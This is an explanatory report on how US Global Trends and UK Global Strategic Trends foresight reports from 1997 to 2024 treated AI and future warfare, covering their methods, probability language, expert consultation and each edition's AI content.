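# How government strategic foresight reports have treated AI and future warfare

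## What are government strategic foresight reports, and who writes them?

Government strategic foresight reports are studies of how the world may change over roughly the next fifteen to thirty years. Defence ministries and intelligence bodies write them, mostly for publication, to give officials who plan armed forces and national strategy several possible futures to plan for. The reports are mostly about population, climate, energy, trade and the balance of power among states. They cover artificial intelligence (AI) as one technology among many, and its effect on war is one part of that coverage. The two main series in English are *Global Trends*, from the US National Intelligence Council, and *Global Strategic Trends* (GST), from the UK Ministry of Defence.

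Defence ministries look this far ahead largely because their equipment lasts so long. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2007), a weapon system can take more than 15 years to design and acquire, and may then stay in service for 20 to 30 years, or up to 50 in some future cases. On those figures, a warship whose design began in 2026 would enter service in the early 2040s and retire in the 2060s or 2070s, so the government ordering it has to guess what it will need over those decades. The ministry's other reasons include the decades it takes to build alliances and the need to recruit and keep people over whole careers.

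### Foresight, forecasts and strategies

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, meant to prepare decision-makers rather than to predict one outcome. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date, such as a 70% chance that the Royal Navy will have an armed ship with no crew aboard in service by the end of 2035. Anyone can check a forecast when its date arrives, and can score the forecaster once enough forecasts have been checked.

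Foresight teams mostly decline to be scored in this way. The seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), or GST 7, starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". Thomas Fingar, then chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, introduced its *Global Trends 2025* (2008) as "more a description of the factors likely to shape events than a prediction".

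The teams instead offer trends, drivers and scenarios. A trend is a direction of change visible today, and a driver is a broad force made up of several trends. GST 7 has 22 trends and six drivers. The trends include societies and economies becoming more automated and more dependent on AI, and the drivers include "technological advances and connectivity". A scenario is a description of a possible future, normally given without a probability, that planners use to test their plans. GST 7 has five scenarios, ranging from a new era of cooperation under the pressure of shared dangers to a major regional war followed by a retreat from global trade. It lists signs to watch for in each scenario. For example, a worldwide agreement on regulating technology would point towards the cooperative future.

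Unlike a foresight report, an annual threat assessment covers dangers that are already apparent. The US intelligence agencies produce one for Congress as their agreed judgement. In a strategy, by contrast, a government decides on its aims and commits money and forces to them.

Foresight supplies material for strategies, and sometimes the link is easy to trace. In 2008 US intelligence planners reworked the four scenarios of *Global Trends 2025* and compared them with the "official future", their term for the assumptions they found in existing government plans. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published the result as the *Quadrennial Intelligence Community Review 2009* (2009). The planners wanted to find "safe bets", capabilities that would be useful in every scenario, and "strategic bets", capabilities worth having only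 against improbable but grave events.

The UK Ministry of Defence has usually followed an edition of *Global Strategic Trends* (GST) with a document closer to military practice. The fourth edition led to *Future Character of Conflict* and the fifth to *Future Operating Environment 2035*, according to the sixth edition (GST 6), published in 2018. *Future Operating Environments 2040*, from March 2026, plays the same role for GST 7. Ministers may not act on any of this work, however. The historian Peter Hennessy, who admired the British studies, told a parliamentary committee in 2010 that as far as he could see the latest one was having no effect on the defence review then under way.

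### The two series

The National Intelligence Council is a centre of strategic thinking that reports to the Director of National Intelligence and writes for the president and senior policymakers. It began its *Global Trends* series with *Global Trends 2010* (1997). The council wanted the second edition, *Global Trends 2015* (2000), to make policymakers think "beyond their inboxes". The first edition relied mainly on experts inside the intelligence agencies, while later teams consulted far more widely. Mathew Burrows led the writing of the 2004, 2008 and 2012 editions.

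The US National Intelligence Council times its *Global Trends* reports for a new or returning president. Every edition except the first came out between the November of a presidential election and the following March. The foreword to the seventh, published in March 2021, describes its intended readers as policymakers "early in each administration" who are drawing up a national security strategy. No edition has appeared since, and the US government has closed the team that wrote the seventh.

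GST grew out of the 1998 Strategic Defence Review, in which the British government said it needed part of the ministry to think about the distant future of the armed forces. Work began in 2001, and the first edition appeared in 2003. The Futures Team of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) writes it. The centre, at Shrivenham, near Swindon, also writes British military doctrine. Norman (2023), a member of the team, called the centre the ministry's "impartial think-tank" in the presentation *Global Strategic Trends Programme* and put its staff at 70, of whom 37 were military and 33 civilian. Foreign officers also work there, and the GST 7 team included people from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. The ministry writes GST for its own planners, the rest of government and allies. Each edition looks about 30 years ahead, and since 2007 new editions have appeared three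 to six years apart.

| Edition | *Global Trends* (US) | Looks ahead to | GST (UK) | Looks ahead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | November 1997 | 2010 | 2003 | about 30 years |
| 2nd | December 2000 | 2015 | between 2003 and 2007 | – |
| 3rd | December 2004 | 2020 | January 2007 | 2036 |
| 4th | November 2008 | 2025 | January 2010 | 2040 |
| 5th | December 2012 | 2030 | June 2014 | 2045 |
| 6th | January 2017 | 2035 | October 2018 | about 2050 |
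| 7th | March 2021 | 2040 | September 2024 | 2055 |

Each American report has looked ahead to a date five years later than the previous one, but the editions have come out about four years apart, so the period they cover has gradually grown, from 13 years in 1997 to 19 in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence has numbered its early reports inconsistently. It lists the 2010 report on its web page as *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* (2010), but calls it the third edition in the full text of GST 7. The table follows the web page, which fits the numbering of later editions.

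The reports are also slightly out of date when they are published. The fifth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* came out at the end of June 2014 but did not consider events after 30 April. For a fast-moving subject such as AI, it is fairer to judge the report by the earlier date.

Neither series is official policy. The British ministry prints a notice in each recent edition that the findings do not represent its policy or the government's, and GST 6 adds that they do represent the view of DCDC. The US National Intelligence Council normally reviews and coordinates its analyses with all the intelligence agencies, but it does not do this for *Global Trends*. It described the 2021 edition as its own perspective and not the "official, coordinated view of the US Intelligence Community", and acknowledged that the report was more speculative than most intelligence work.

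This distance is deliberate. In its instructions for the 2007 British edition, the ministry told DCDC that much of the programme's value came from its independence of the ministry's own decisions. Statements about AI in either series are therefore not binding on anyone. They show what a well-informed official team thought plausible at the time, not a government's plan or the agencies' joint judgement.

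### AI, autonomy and the human role

Statements about AI in war can refer to very different systems. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as picking out vehicles in drone video. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches people across most mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds them. The large language models of the 2020s are too broad to count as narrow AI, and people disagree about whether the best of them amount to AGI.

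An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. It does not need general intelligence. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that, in automatic mode, detect and fire at incoming missiles on their own. So a writer can expect autonomous weapons to spread without expecting AGI, and vice versa.

Military writers describe the human role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. In an air-defence battery with a human in the loop, an operator must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the battery fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the decision once the battery is running. These labels describe the system's design and can overstate how much control people have in practice, since an operator with two seconds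 to object is on the loop but may not be able to do much.

Capability claims also differ from adoption claims. A capability claim is about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, for example that by 2030 an AI pilot will beat trained human pilots in air combat. An adoption claim is about when armed forces will use AI at scale, for example that by 2040 uncrewed aircraft will fly most of an air force's combat missions. One good test flight could settle the capability claim, but adoption also depends on budgets, doctrine, law, commanders' trust and how soon the air force retires the aircraft it already owns. A writer who is right about the capability could therefore still be wrong by twenty years about when the air force adopts it.

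GST 7 makes much the same distinction in its list of the large uncertainties of the coming decades. It says technical progress is hard to anticipate, but adds: "Perhaps more important is how people, societies and states will adapt to developments". The phrase "AI will transform warfare" is ambiguous because it could be about the technology or about how armies adapt to it.

### How likely is "likely"?

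Intelligence analysts usually express probability in estimative language, words such as "likely" or "remote", and rarely in numbers. Some official bodies tie these words to fixed ranges of probability, a practice that goes back to a 1951 American estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

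Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out the current US ranges. The British equivalent is the "probability yardstick". Defence Intelligence, the ministry's intelligence arm, developed the first version in the early 2000s. The whole British assessment community now uses an updated version, set out in the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

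| US directive | Probability | UK yardstick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
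| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Intelligence* (2023) explains that the British scale has gaps because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Both countries also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can call an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement because the sources are thin. The American directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers tend to confuse them.

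None of this applies neatly to the foresight reports. The current version of the US directive dates from 2015, after five of the seven American editions had appeared. The British series has changed its practice more than once. In the 2007 edition, DCDC used its own scale, on which "will" meant more than 95%, "likely" more than 60%, "may" more than 10% and "unlikely" less than 10%. An outcome with a 30% chance is therefore "unlikely" on today's yardstick, but DCDC would have said in 2007 that it "may" happen.

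By 2014 the team had dropped probabilities altogether. GST 6 argues that such figures would be "simplistic, and probably misleading" over 30 years. That worry about false precision is reasonable, but leaving out probabilities also makes the reports much harder to prove wrong. GST 7 went back to using "likely" and "almost certainly", but its chapter on method contains no scale for the words. It also relies heavily on "may" and "could", as when it says that regulation "may struggle to keep pace" with AI. The 2007 scale would put the chance of that somewhere above 10%, while the yardstick gives no range for "may".

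## How do the authors consult experts and turn their views into a report?

Small teams of officials write both series. They travel, hold workshops, commission papers and show drafts to outsiders, and they meet thousands of people. But the officials decide whom to ask and what to keep, and they do not publish what each expert told them. A judgement about AI in either series is therefore the team's own, and readers cannot tell how many of the people consulted would have agreed with it.

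### How the American team worked

The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group produced *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021. According to the foreword, the team first reviewed earlier editions for lessons, then gathered material through consultations, data collection and commissioned research. It then outlined and drafted the report, and asked people inside and outside government to criticise the draft. The research took about three years.

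The council described the opening stage more fully in the 2017 edition. Work began in 2014, when scholars listed the planning assumptions behind American policy that both parties had shared since 1945. The team then considered which assumptions were most likely to fail under future conditions. Gregory Treverton, then the council's chairman, called the list "stunningly long" and many of its entries "half-buried". The exercise helped the team decide which issues to study and which countries to visit.

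According to the National Intelligence Council, the team for its 2017 *Global Trends* report visited 36 countries and territories and met about 2,500 people, including officials, scientists, religious leaders and students. For the 2012 edition, *Global Trends 2030*, the council held meetings in ten American states, many of them at universities, and took its first draft to nearly 20 countries. It also ran a public blog, which by mid-October 2012 had more than 140 posts, 200 comments and 71,000 hits. The council gave no totals for the 2021 edition, but the people it met included high-school students in Washington, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America.

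Meeting so many kinds of people is a good way to find out what Washington has overlooked about a subject like religion in Africa, but it is less useful for a technical question. The council did not break down its total of 2,500 people to show how many had built or studied AI, so the figure is little help in judging the quality of the advice it received on the subject.

More specialised knowledge came from commissioned papers. Fourteen organisations did research for the 2021 edition, including think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and RAND, the forecasting company Oxford Economics and the US government's National Science Foundation. A separate group of 17 regional experts wrote outlooks for five and 20 years ahead. The 2017 team thanked Strategic Business Insights, a consultancy, for "extensive and sophisticated support" on technology, and the firm was also among the 14 in 2021.

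Contractors also ran simulations in which teams of experts played the main international actors and responded to one another's moves. If one team plays China and another Japan, each may react in ways an analyst working alone would not have considered. The 2017 team used such exercises to explore the future of regions, the security environment and the world economy. A simulation depends heavily on its starting conditions, so players who are told to assume the AI available at the time will not discover what happens when one side has much better AI.

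The 2021 team arranged its material from most to least certain. It began with the "structural forces" of demographics, environment, economics and technology, which the council believed it could project with a "reasonable degree of confidence". It then covered the dynamics of societies, states and the international system, which it thought less certain because they depend on human choices. It ended with scenarios built from the largest uncertainties. Grouping technology with demographics made projections about technology look more reliable than they were. Demographers had a solid base for their figures because almost everyone who will be over 20 in 2040 was already alive when the report came out, but nobody had a comparable base for projecting AI.

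Staff from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Department and other agencies took part in workshops, commented on drafts and wrote some of the content. The council also thanked 26 named scholars and other experts for comments on early drafts and outlines. For the 2008 edition, it asked RAND to critique a draft. RAND then wrote a paper about the policy implications, which the council, as an intelligence body, could not discuss itself. The Wilson Center's *Review of the National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2025 Report* (2008) records a second outside review, a July 2008 meeting of environment, population and security experts. They concentrated on the chapters about demography and scarce resources, so they were unlikely to catch a mistake about military technology.

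### The 2008 workshops on war in 2025

Three workshops held for that same 2008 edition show most clearly how the council has gathered opinions about war. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy, convened them in March, April and May 2008, and Newmyer and Rosen (2008) summarised the findings in *2025 Security Environment*.

The first workshop produced three scenarios, a baseline and two variants. On 4 April technical experts met in Burlington, Massachusetts, to consider what fighting might look like in 2025. According to the National Intelligence Council's *The Character of Conflict in 2025*, they received a short paper on trends in conflict beforehand and used the three scenarios to structure their discussion. On 5 May regional experts met in Arlington, Virginia. According to Newmyer and Rosen's *Regional Conflict 2025* (2008), they worked through four scenarios, developed in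 the two earlier meetings, about the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction between Egypt and Pakistan.

In the baseline scenario, wars between states continued to become rarer and less important, while the spread of technology made civil wars and attacks by non-state groups potentially larger and more intense. Newmyer and Rosen also looked for ways these trends might reverse and listed early-warning signs. The technical experts joined after others had drawn up the political scenarios, so they could describe weapons that might suit those worlds but had less opportunity to propose a world created by a new technology.

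The National Intelligence Council dealt with civilian technology separately. Its project page lists a conference on "disruptive civil technologies" on 10 April, six days after the technical workshop, and a conference on the security environment on 9 June. AI has since turned out to be a civilian technology with large military uses, so it fits awkwardly into a programme divided this way.

The main scenarios in the 2008 edition came from a method called "intuitive logics", which the oil company Shell pioneered. Gilbert (2012) explains in *Aspirations and Anxieties* that participants use their own knowledge to identify the main forces at work and then develop several internally consistent stories, which they treat as equally probable. The council's team added numbers only in the final stage, using International Futures, a computer model of 183 countries developed at the University of Denver.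 The model could calculate what a story implied for, say, a country's share of world power, but it could not show that the story was likely.

Gilbert concludes that readers can learn more from the resulting scenarios about American assumptions in 2008 than about 2025. She is openly hostile to American foreign policy in her thesis, and much of her argument concerns globalisation. But her point about the scenarios holds regardless of one's politics, because a method that relies on what experts find plausible will tend to leave out what they find far-fetched at the time.

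### How the British team produced GST 7

The Futures Team at the Ministry of Defence's think-tank began GST 7 with a map of the world as a system. Society, economy and environment were the three subsystems at the centre. The team surrounded them with what it called "ring roads", which included governance, relations among the powers, information and technology, and conflict and security.

The team first studied nine regions and five "shared spaces": the Arctic, the Antarctic, the oceans, outer space and cyberspace. It then compared the results to find worldwide trends. For each topic, a small group within the team collected data, did its own research and ran workshops. Outside specialists checked the findings for logic and quality of evidence, and the team reviewed them again for contradictions. The team says these checks applied particularly to findings on emerging technology.

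A systems approach can find connections that a panel of technologists might miss. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests that East Asian countries may turn to automation to compensate for ageing and shrinking populations. By that reasoning, demand for AI depends partly on birth rates, and an army short of recruits has a reason to buy robots even if they perform no better than soldiers.

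The ministry's consultation figures are larger than any the Americans have published. In the course of the work on GST 7, the team:

- made visits, in person or online, to 40 countries
- dealt with 47 academic institutions
- "engaged" more than 10,000 people
- gathered more than 60 research papers.

The ministry does not define "engaged", which could cover both someone who wrote a long paper and someone who sat in the audience at a conference.

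The research papers are easier to assess, because the bibliography lists 40 of them. Postgraduate interns at the think tank wrote 16. Most of the others came from universities, other think tanks such as Chatham House and RAND Europe, and government bodies such as the Met Office. All but four date from 2022 or earlier, although the ministry published GST 7 in September 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most of the listed research predates wide public awareness of large language models.

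None of the 40 titles mentions AI. The closest are a 2023 paper by the ministry's science laboratory on advances in information technology up to 2055 and a 2021 paper by the economist Daniel Susskind on the future of work. The team may still have had research on AI. The ministry counts more than 60 papers, so at least 20 are missing from the list, and papers on cyber operations or work may well discuss AI.

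The team also carried out an AI-based literature review and got approval to test large language models, whose results it always cross-checked. The team does not say what the models contributed.

### Ranking trends by impact and influence

The team ended its research with 22 trends and used two charts to decide which deserved most attention. The first plots each trend by its impact on global security and the uncertainty about how it will develop. High-impact trends call for planning now if uncertainty is low and for watching if it is high. The UK Ministry of Defence based the positions on its own analysis and on contacts with its network of strategists and foresight specialists, and it describes the ratings as subjective. The axes run from "lower" to "high", without numbers.

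The second chart comes from cross-impact analysis, a method for judging how strongly each trend affects every other. An analyst lists the trends down the side and across the top of a grid, then scores the influence of each row on each column. With 22 trends, there are 462 scores. In the published chart, thin lines between trends show a medium influence and thick lines show a high influence. The ministry left out weaker links.

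A small invented example shows how the method works. Take three factors and score influence from 0 for none to 3 for strong:

| Influence of the row on the column | AI | Power competition | Governance pressure | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Power competition | 3 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Governance pressure | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |

In the first row, AI strongly affects competition among the powers (3), perhaps because each fears that a rival will get ahead, and moderately affects the pressure on governments (2), perhaps through lost jobs. The row adds up to 5, the highest total, so AI is the most influential of the three factors. The total is 4 for competition and 2 for governance. Each column total shows how much the other factors affect that one, and it is 4 for both AI and competition and 3 for governance.

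The grid can also show indirect effects, the "second and third order consequences" that the British team was looking for. Competition has a weak direct effect on governance (1), but it strongly drives AI (3), which puts moderate pressure on governments (2). One common way to estimate the strength of such a chain is to multiply its scores, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. In this example, rivalry among the powers strains governments mainly by speeding up AI. A reader who considered the trends one at a time could easily miss this.

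However, the grid contains no dates. Suppose one expert thinks AI will take over most military staff work by 2030, and another thinks this will happen in 2055. Both could give AI a 3 for its effect on power competition and produce identical grids. Yet the first expert's view should change what a defence ministry buys this year, while the second's need not. Some early versions of cross-impact analysis did start from the probability of each event by a given year, but the chart in GST 7 shows only the strength of influence.

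A single score can also change the rankings. If someone raised the effect of governance on AI from 1 to 3, on the grounds that governments could regulate it heavily, the row sum for governance would rise from 2 to 4 and equal that for competition. Averages can hide such disputes. If half of a panel scores a link 3 and the other half scores it 0, the average is 1.5, the same as if half had scored it 1 and half 2.

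### Testing findings against five futures

The next stage was to ask which findings would hold in different worlds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), or FOEs 2040, applies GST 7 to military operations. Its authors scanned for trends, threats and opportunities, held workshops with defence and science experts, and tested the implications against the five scenarios in GST 7, which the ministry calls "pathways". They then sorted the results into three classes:

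- **Good bets** appear in all the futures. One is that it will be hard to keep a technological lead. The ministry advises those who design the forces to address these directly.
- **Probable bets** appear in many of the futures and would matter a good deal. One is that some actors will use quantum computers to read intercepted messages in real time.
- **"High impact, low probability" bets** are unlikely but would have far-reaching consequences, as when some megacities become military powers in their own right. For these the ministry recommends either a contingency plan or a conscious decision to accept the risk.

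AI as a core part of military decision-making is a good bet, while the arrival of artificial superintelligence is in the low-probability class.

The sorting resembles the American planners' "safe bets" and "strategic bets" from 2009, although the Americans were choosing capabilities to invest in and the British team was describing features of the world. This is a sensible way to plan when nobody knows which future will come, because a force designed around the good bets should be of some use in any of the five futures.

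But counting the scenarios in which a development appears does not give its probability. Suppose a development occurs in four of the five pathways, and one of the five must happen. If all five are equally likely, the development has an 80% chance. If the one pathway without it has a 60% chance, the development's chance falls to 40%, and the "probable" bet will more likely fail than succeed. The ministry does not assign probabilities to the pathways, so a reader cannot tell which case applies. The third class rests on a direct judgement that something is unlikely, and the ministry publishes no figure for that either.

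The choice of scenarios matters even more for AI. The pathways grew out of a model with two variables: whether states hold most of the power or share it with other actors, and whether those actors cooperate or compete. The UK Ministry of Defence says the pathways also cover different technological advances. But in its lists of signs to watch for in the pathways, technology appears mostly as something to regulate or set standards for, or as weapons and space systems. None of the signs concerns how capable AI becomes, or how soon. A finding that holds in all five pathways may therefore not hold if AI advances much faster than the authors expected.

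### How Delphi surveys and scored forecasts differ

Other methods record expert opinion better. In a Delphi survey, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, organisers put the same questions to a panel whose members answer anonymously. They send back a summary, ask those with unusual answers to give their reasons, and invite everyone to revise. After a few rounds they report the median answer and the spread. For example, a panel asked when a major army will first let software approve most of its air strikes might give a median of 2038, with half of the answers between 2031 and 2052. A planner would learn as much from the width of that range as from the median.

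Forecasts can also be scored by checking the answers against events. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, an expert might give a 70% chance that an armed Royal Navy ship with no crew aboard will enter service by the end of 2035. The expert would score 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A single score is little evidence of skill, but average scores over dozens of questions distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones.

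The foresight teams publish much less than this. They name many of the people they consulted but do not attribute opinions to them, so readers cannot tell whether the AI specialists, if there were any, agreed with the final text. The teams report disagreement only in general terms. GST 7 identifies trends that pull in opposite directions, such as cooperation and confrontation, but gives no count of how many experts expected each to prevail. The British team used surveys, among other techniques, but did not publish the answers in GST 7, and neither team has published a set of probabilities from the people it consulted.

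There are good reasons not to rely on forecasts alone, since a 30-year forecast can only be scored too late to help anyone, and a question precise enough to score may miss what planners most need to know. Surveys are also limited by who answers them. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) includes a survey of 357 geostrategists and foresight practitioners about the world in 2035. The number and background of the respondents are clear, but they belong to much the same profession as the people who advise the governments.

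Scenarios can still be combined with probability forecasts. The British team could have asked as few as 200 of its 10,000 contacts for probabilities on a dozen questions about military AI in 2030 and 2035, and published the answers next to its scenarios. Readers would then have seen where respondents disagreed, and could soon have begun to check the forecasts against events. NATO's technology reports are somewhat closer to this approach, since they draw on an expert survey and on counts of scientific publications.

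### Whom the teams consulted about AI

The acknowledgements are the best public evidence of whose advice on AI the teams sought. The National Intelligence Council's 2021 list includes far more international relations scholars than technologists. It includes no company or laboratory that specialises in AI and no organisation devoted to AI safety. It includes three people well known in technology or technology policy. Jason Matheny is listed among those who commented on drafts and outlines, and James Manyika and DJ Patil are among those who wrote papers, organised workshops or gave presentations. The council does not give their affiliations or record what they contributed. The 2017 acknowledgements include no AI laboratory either.

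The list in GST 7 includes three Microsoft employees and companies such as Shell, Lockheed Martin Space and PricewaterhouseCoopers, but no specialist AI laboratory or AI-safety body. It includes the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but not the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up within that department in 2023. For FOEs 2040, the UK Ministry of Defence thanks only British defence, science and intelligence bodies, NATO's foresight staff and the defence organisations of allies and partners.

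The teams state that these lists are incomplete. Someone from an AI laboratory may have spoken at a workshop without being thanked by name, and staff at a defence science laboratory may know the field well. But the lists show which contributions the teams thought most worth acknowledging, and by that measure neither AI developers nor AI-safety researchers were prominent contributors.

The two governments also consulted each other. The National Intelligence Council thanked the British think-tank in 2017 and 2021, and the think-tank worked with foresight specialists in the United States on GST 7. RAND or its European arm did research for both governments, and both drew on Chatham House and on the foresight units of Singapore and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. When the American and British reports agree about AI, it may be because they drew on the same people.

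## What did Global Trends say about AI in war from 1997 to 2021?

In its 1997 and 2000 reports, the US National Intelligence Council discussed precision weapons and computer networks in future wars, but not AI. By 2008 it mentioned AI and robots in war, but only in passing. In 2017 it imagined military AI helping to cause a nuclear attack. The seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040* (2021), predicted strong advantages for countries that built AI into their armed forces, but its passage on "AI enhanced warfare" is only two sentences long. Most of the detail is in a companion paper about the battlefield of 2040.

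### Precision weapons and networks, 1997 and 2000

The first edition, *Global Trends 2010*, has two paragraphs on military technology and does not mention AI or robots anywhere. The council expected precision-guided munitions and information technology to remain the "hallmarks" of what American officers called the revolution in military affairs, the idea that sensors, networks and guided weapons would change how armies fight. It judged that no country would match American battlefield technology by 2010, and that rivals, having watched Iraq lose a conventional war in 1991, would turn to terrorism or to chemical or biological weapons instead. The council tried to forecast the most likely results of existing trends rather than surprises, because it thought real breaks with the past were rare.

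*Global Trends 2015*, published by the National Intelligence Council in 2000, named science and technology as one of its seven drivers. The council expected the United States to still have a strong lead in 2015 in precision weapons and "battlefield awareness", a commander's up-to-date picture of where everyone is. The report describes computers that collect information and pass it on, but its chapters on science and conflict do not suggest that machines would interpret the information or decide how to act on it. It mentions uncrewed aircraft as a means of delivering chemical or biological weapons. The council said it did not know how quickly terrorists or hostile states would master cyber warfare, or whether it would ever become a decisive way of fighting.

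The same edition makes a general point about military technology that applies to AI. Defence spending outside the United States had fallen by about half since the late 1980s, while the number of technologies with military uses was growing, so armed forces would be unable to afford everything that worked. The National Intelligence Council wrote that, in many cases, political backing and money would determine which technologies reached the field, rather than military potential. It concluded that nobody could accurately forecast which technologies future adversaries would use, or in what quantity.

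The National Intelligence Council noted that civilian technology was already driving military technology in many countries. It expected states to gain an advantage if they linked their commercial firms to their arms makers.

### AI enters the series, 2004 to 2017

The third edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Mapping the Global Future* (2004), had terrorism and the rise of China and India as its main security concerns, and it discussed computers in conflict mainly as targets. The council expected more groups, including terrorists, to become able to attack the internet, telephone networks and the systems that control power grids and refineries. It also warned that conventional weapons with longer range, better accuracy and more destructive power would encourage states to strike first. The council repeated this argument in 2021, this time about hypersonic missiles.

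The 2008 edition, *Global Trends 2025*, briefly mentioned AI in a passage on the changing character of conflict. It said that precision weapons, better surveillance, better command and control, and the growing use of AI and robotics were together making information more important in war. It made no separate forecast for AI, but predicted that by 2025 some states would probably field countermeasures, such as lasers and anti-satellite weapons, designed to disable sensors and communications.

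A commissioned study lay behind the technology in that edition. SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, the consultancy that later became Strategic Business Insights, looked for civilian technologies that could noticeably strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. The National Intelligence Council held its April 2008 conference on "disruptive civil technologies" as part of the same work. The consultants settled on six:

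- technologies that slow ageing
- energy storage
- biofuels and bio-based chemicals
- clean coal
- service robots
- the internet of things, meaning everyday objects connected to networks.

The list included AI only under service robots, a category that covered robots and uncrewed vehicles outside factories, as software that the more advanced machines might use. This was reasonable in 2008, when most of AI's visible successes were parts of other products. But it meant that the consultants considered what robots would do, but not what would happen if the software itself became much more capable.

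In the fifth edition, *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the council again covered robots, grouping them with self-driving vehicles and 3D printing under automation and manufacturing. It expected armed forces to use more robots for jobs that soldiers already did, to keep soldiers out of danger and reduce the number of troops that some operations needed.

The sixth edition, from January 2017, went further. The National Intelligence Council discussed the spread of fully autonomous weapons and argued that they might make wars easier to start, because a government that sends machines risks fewer of its own people. It also thought an attacker might use swarms of uncrewed systems to overwhelm a defence.

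One of the three scenarios in that edition, "Orbits", gives AI a more specific role. India and Pakistan mobilise after bombings in New Delhi, and cyber attacks leave both governments unsure of what is happening. AI systems advising the commanders then misinterpret signals meant to deter as signs of an intention to attack. The crisis ends with the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People control the weapons and make every decision, but the AI gives them bad advice that they have little time to check. A rule requiring a human in the loop would therefore not have prevented the outcome.

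### From narrow AI to AGI in Global Trends 2040

By 2021 AI had its own section in *Technology*, a chapter of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*. After consulting "technology leaders", the council singled out AI, biotechnology, and advanced materials and manufacturing for their potential to transform societies. It defined AI broadly, as cognition and creative problem-solving by machines. The definition covered everything from narrow AI to AGI, which the council treated as a future system that may match or exceed human understanding.

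A chart in the chapter sets this range against a timeline from 1970 to 2060. The National Intelligence Council gave aircraft autopilots, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles as examples of narrow AI. It gave no date or probability for AGI, and noted only that its "emergence and capability are unclear". The chart also has no category between a machine that performs one task and one that equals a human mind, so a system that handles hundreds of tasks, some better than most people and some badly, does not fit either description.

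The council was bolder about civilian life. It expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, to transform almost all industries and to make teams of people and machines common in many jobs. On war, the National Intelligence Council made three predictions:

- AI will give strong advantages to countries that build it into their military systems.
- It will improve the performance of existing weapons, defences and security systems, both physical and cyber.
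- Techniques for confusing or defeating an enemy's AI are likely to appear as well.

In the second prediction, the council treated military AI as a way to improve weapons that armies already own. The council had raised the possibility of AGI a page earlier, but did not discuss it in the passage on war. The report therefore does not explain what an army could do with machines that equal human intelligence, or what an enemy without them would face.

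The council argued that countries that can afford to develop and adopt AI now gain "disproportionate advantages". Other points in the chapter support this. Organisations that depend on AI need huge amounts of data, so those already collecting and classifying it have a head start. Leadership in technology takes decades of investment in skilled people, basic knowledge and supply chains, so the countries concentrating their resources today are likely to lead in 2040. The time from developing a technology to retiring it is shrinking from decades to years. A country trying to catch up may therefore have to choose a system before it understands the consequences, and that system may turn out to be a dead end.

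But the National Intelligence Council also expected many AI developments to be available worldwide, and new applications to spread quickly to nearly every region. An early lead may last only a few years if the military value of AI comes mainly from software that others can copy, but it may grow if that value comes from things that are hard to copy, such as combat data, engineers and computing power. The council described both tendencies and did not judge which would be stronger in war.

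### Faster wars and unintended escalation

The technology chapter contains a short warning that widespread adoption of AI, particularly in war, raises the risk of deliberate misuse and of "unintended engagement or escalation". The National Intelligence Council explained this risk in the chapter on international affairs, arguing that wars between states will probably escalate faster and with less warning than before.

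The council reasoned that cheap sensors and data analysis could "revolutionize" the detection of targets by 2040, but would also produce more data than people can handle. Without AI and other algorithmic aids, many armed forces would struggle to make sense of the data or prepare options for their political leaders. Faster and longer-range weapons would also leave less time to respond. The council therefore expected an advantage for countries that spread out their forces, speed up their decision-making and "delegate or even automate" some decisions. It thought the extra speed would make miscalculation, and therefore accidental escalation to full-scale war, more likely.

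Suppose two countries each link their air defences to software that can fire within seconds, because a system that waits for a general's approval may lose its radars before the answer comes. A sensor fault then makes a civilian aircraft look like a missile, and the first country's system fires. The second country's system detects the launch and fires back. By the time anyone in either capital has worked out what happened, both sides have casualties, and neither can easily prove that the first shot was a mistake. Each government's decision was sensible given what the other might do, but together the two decisions made an accident much harder to stop.

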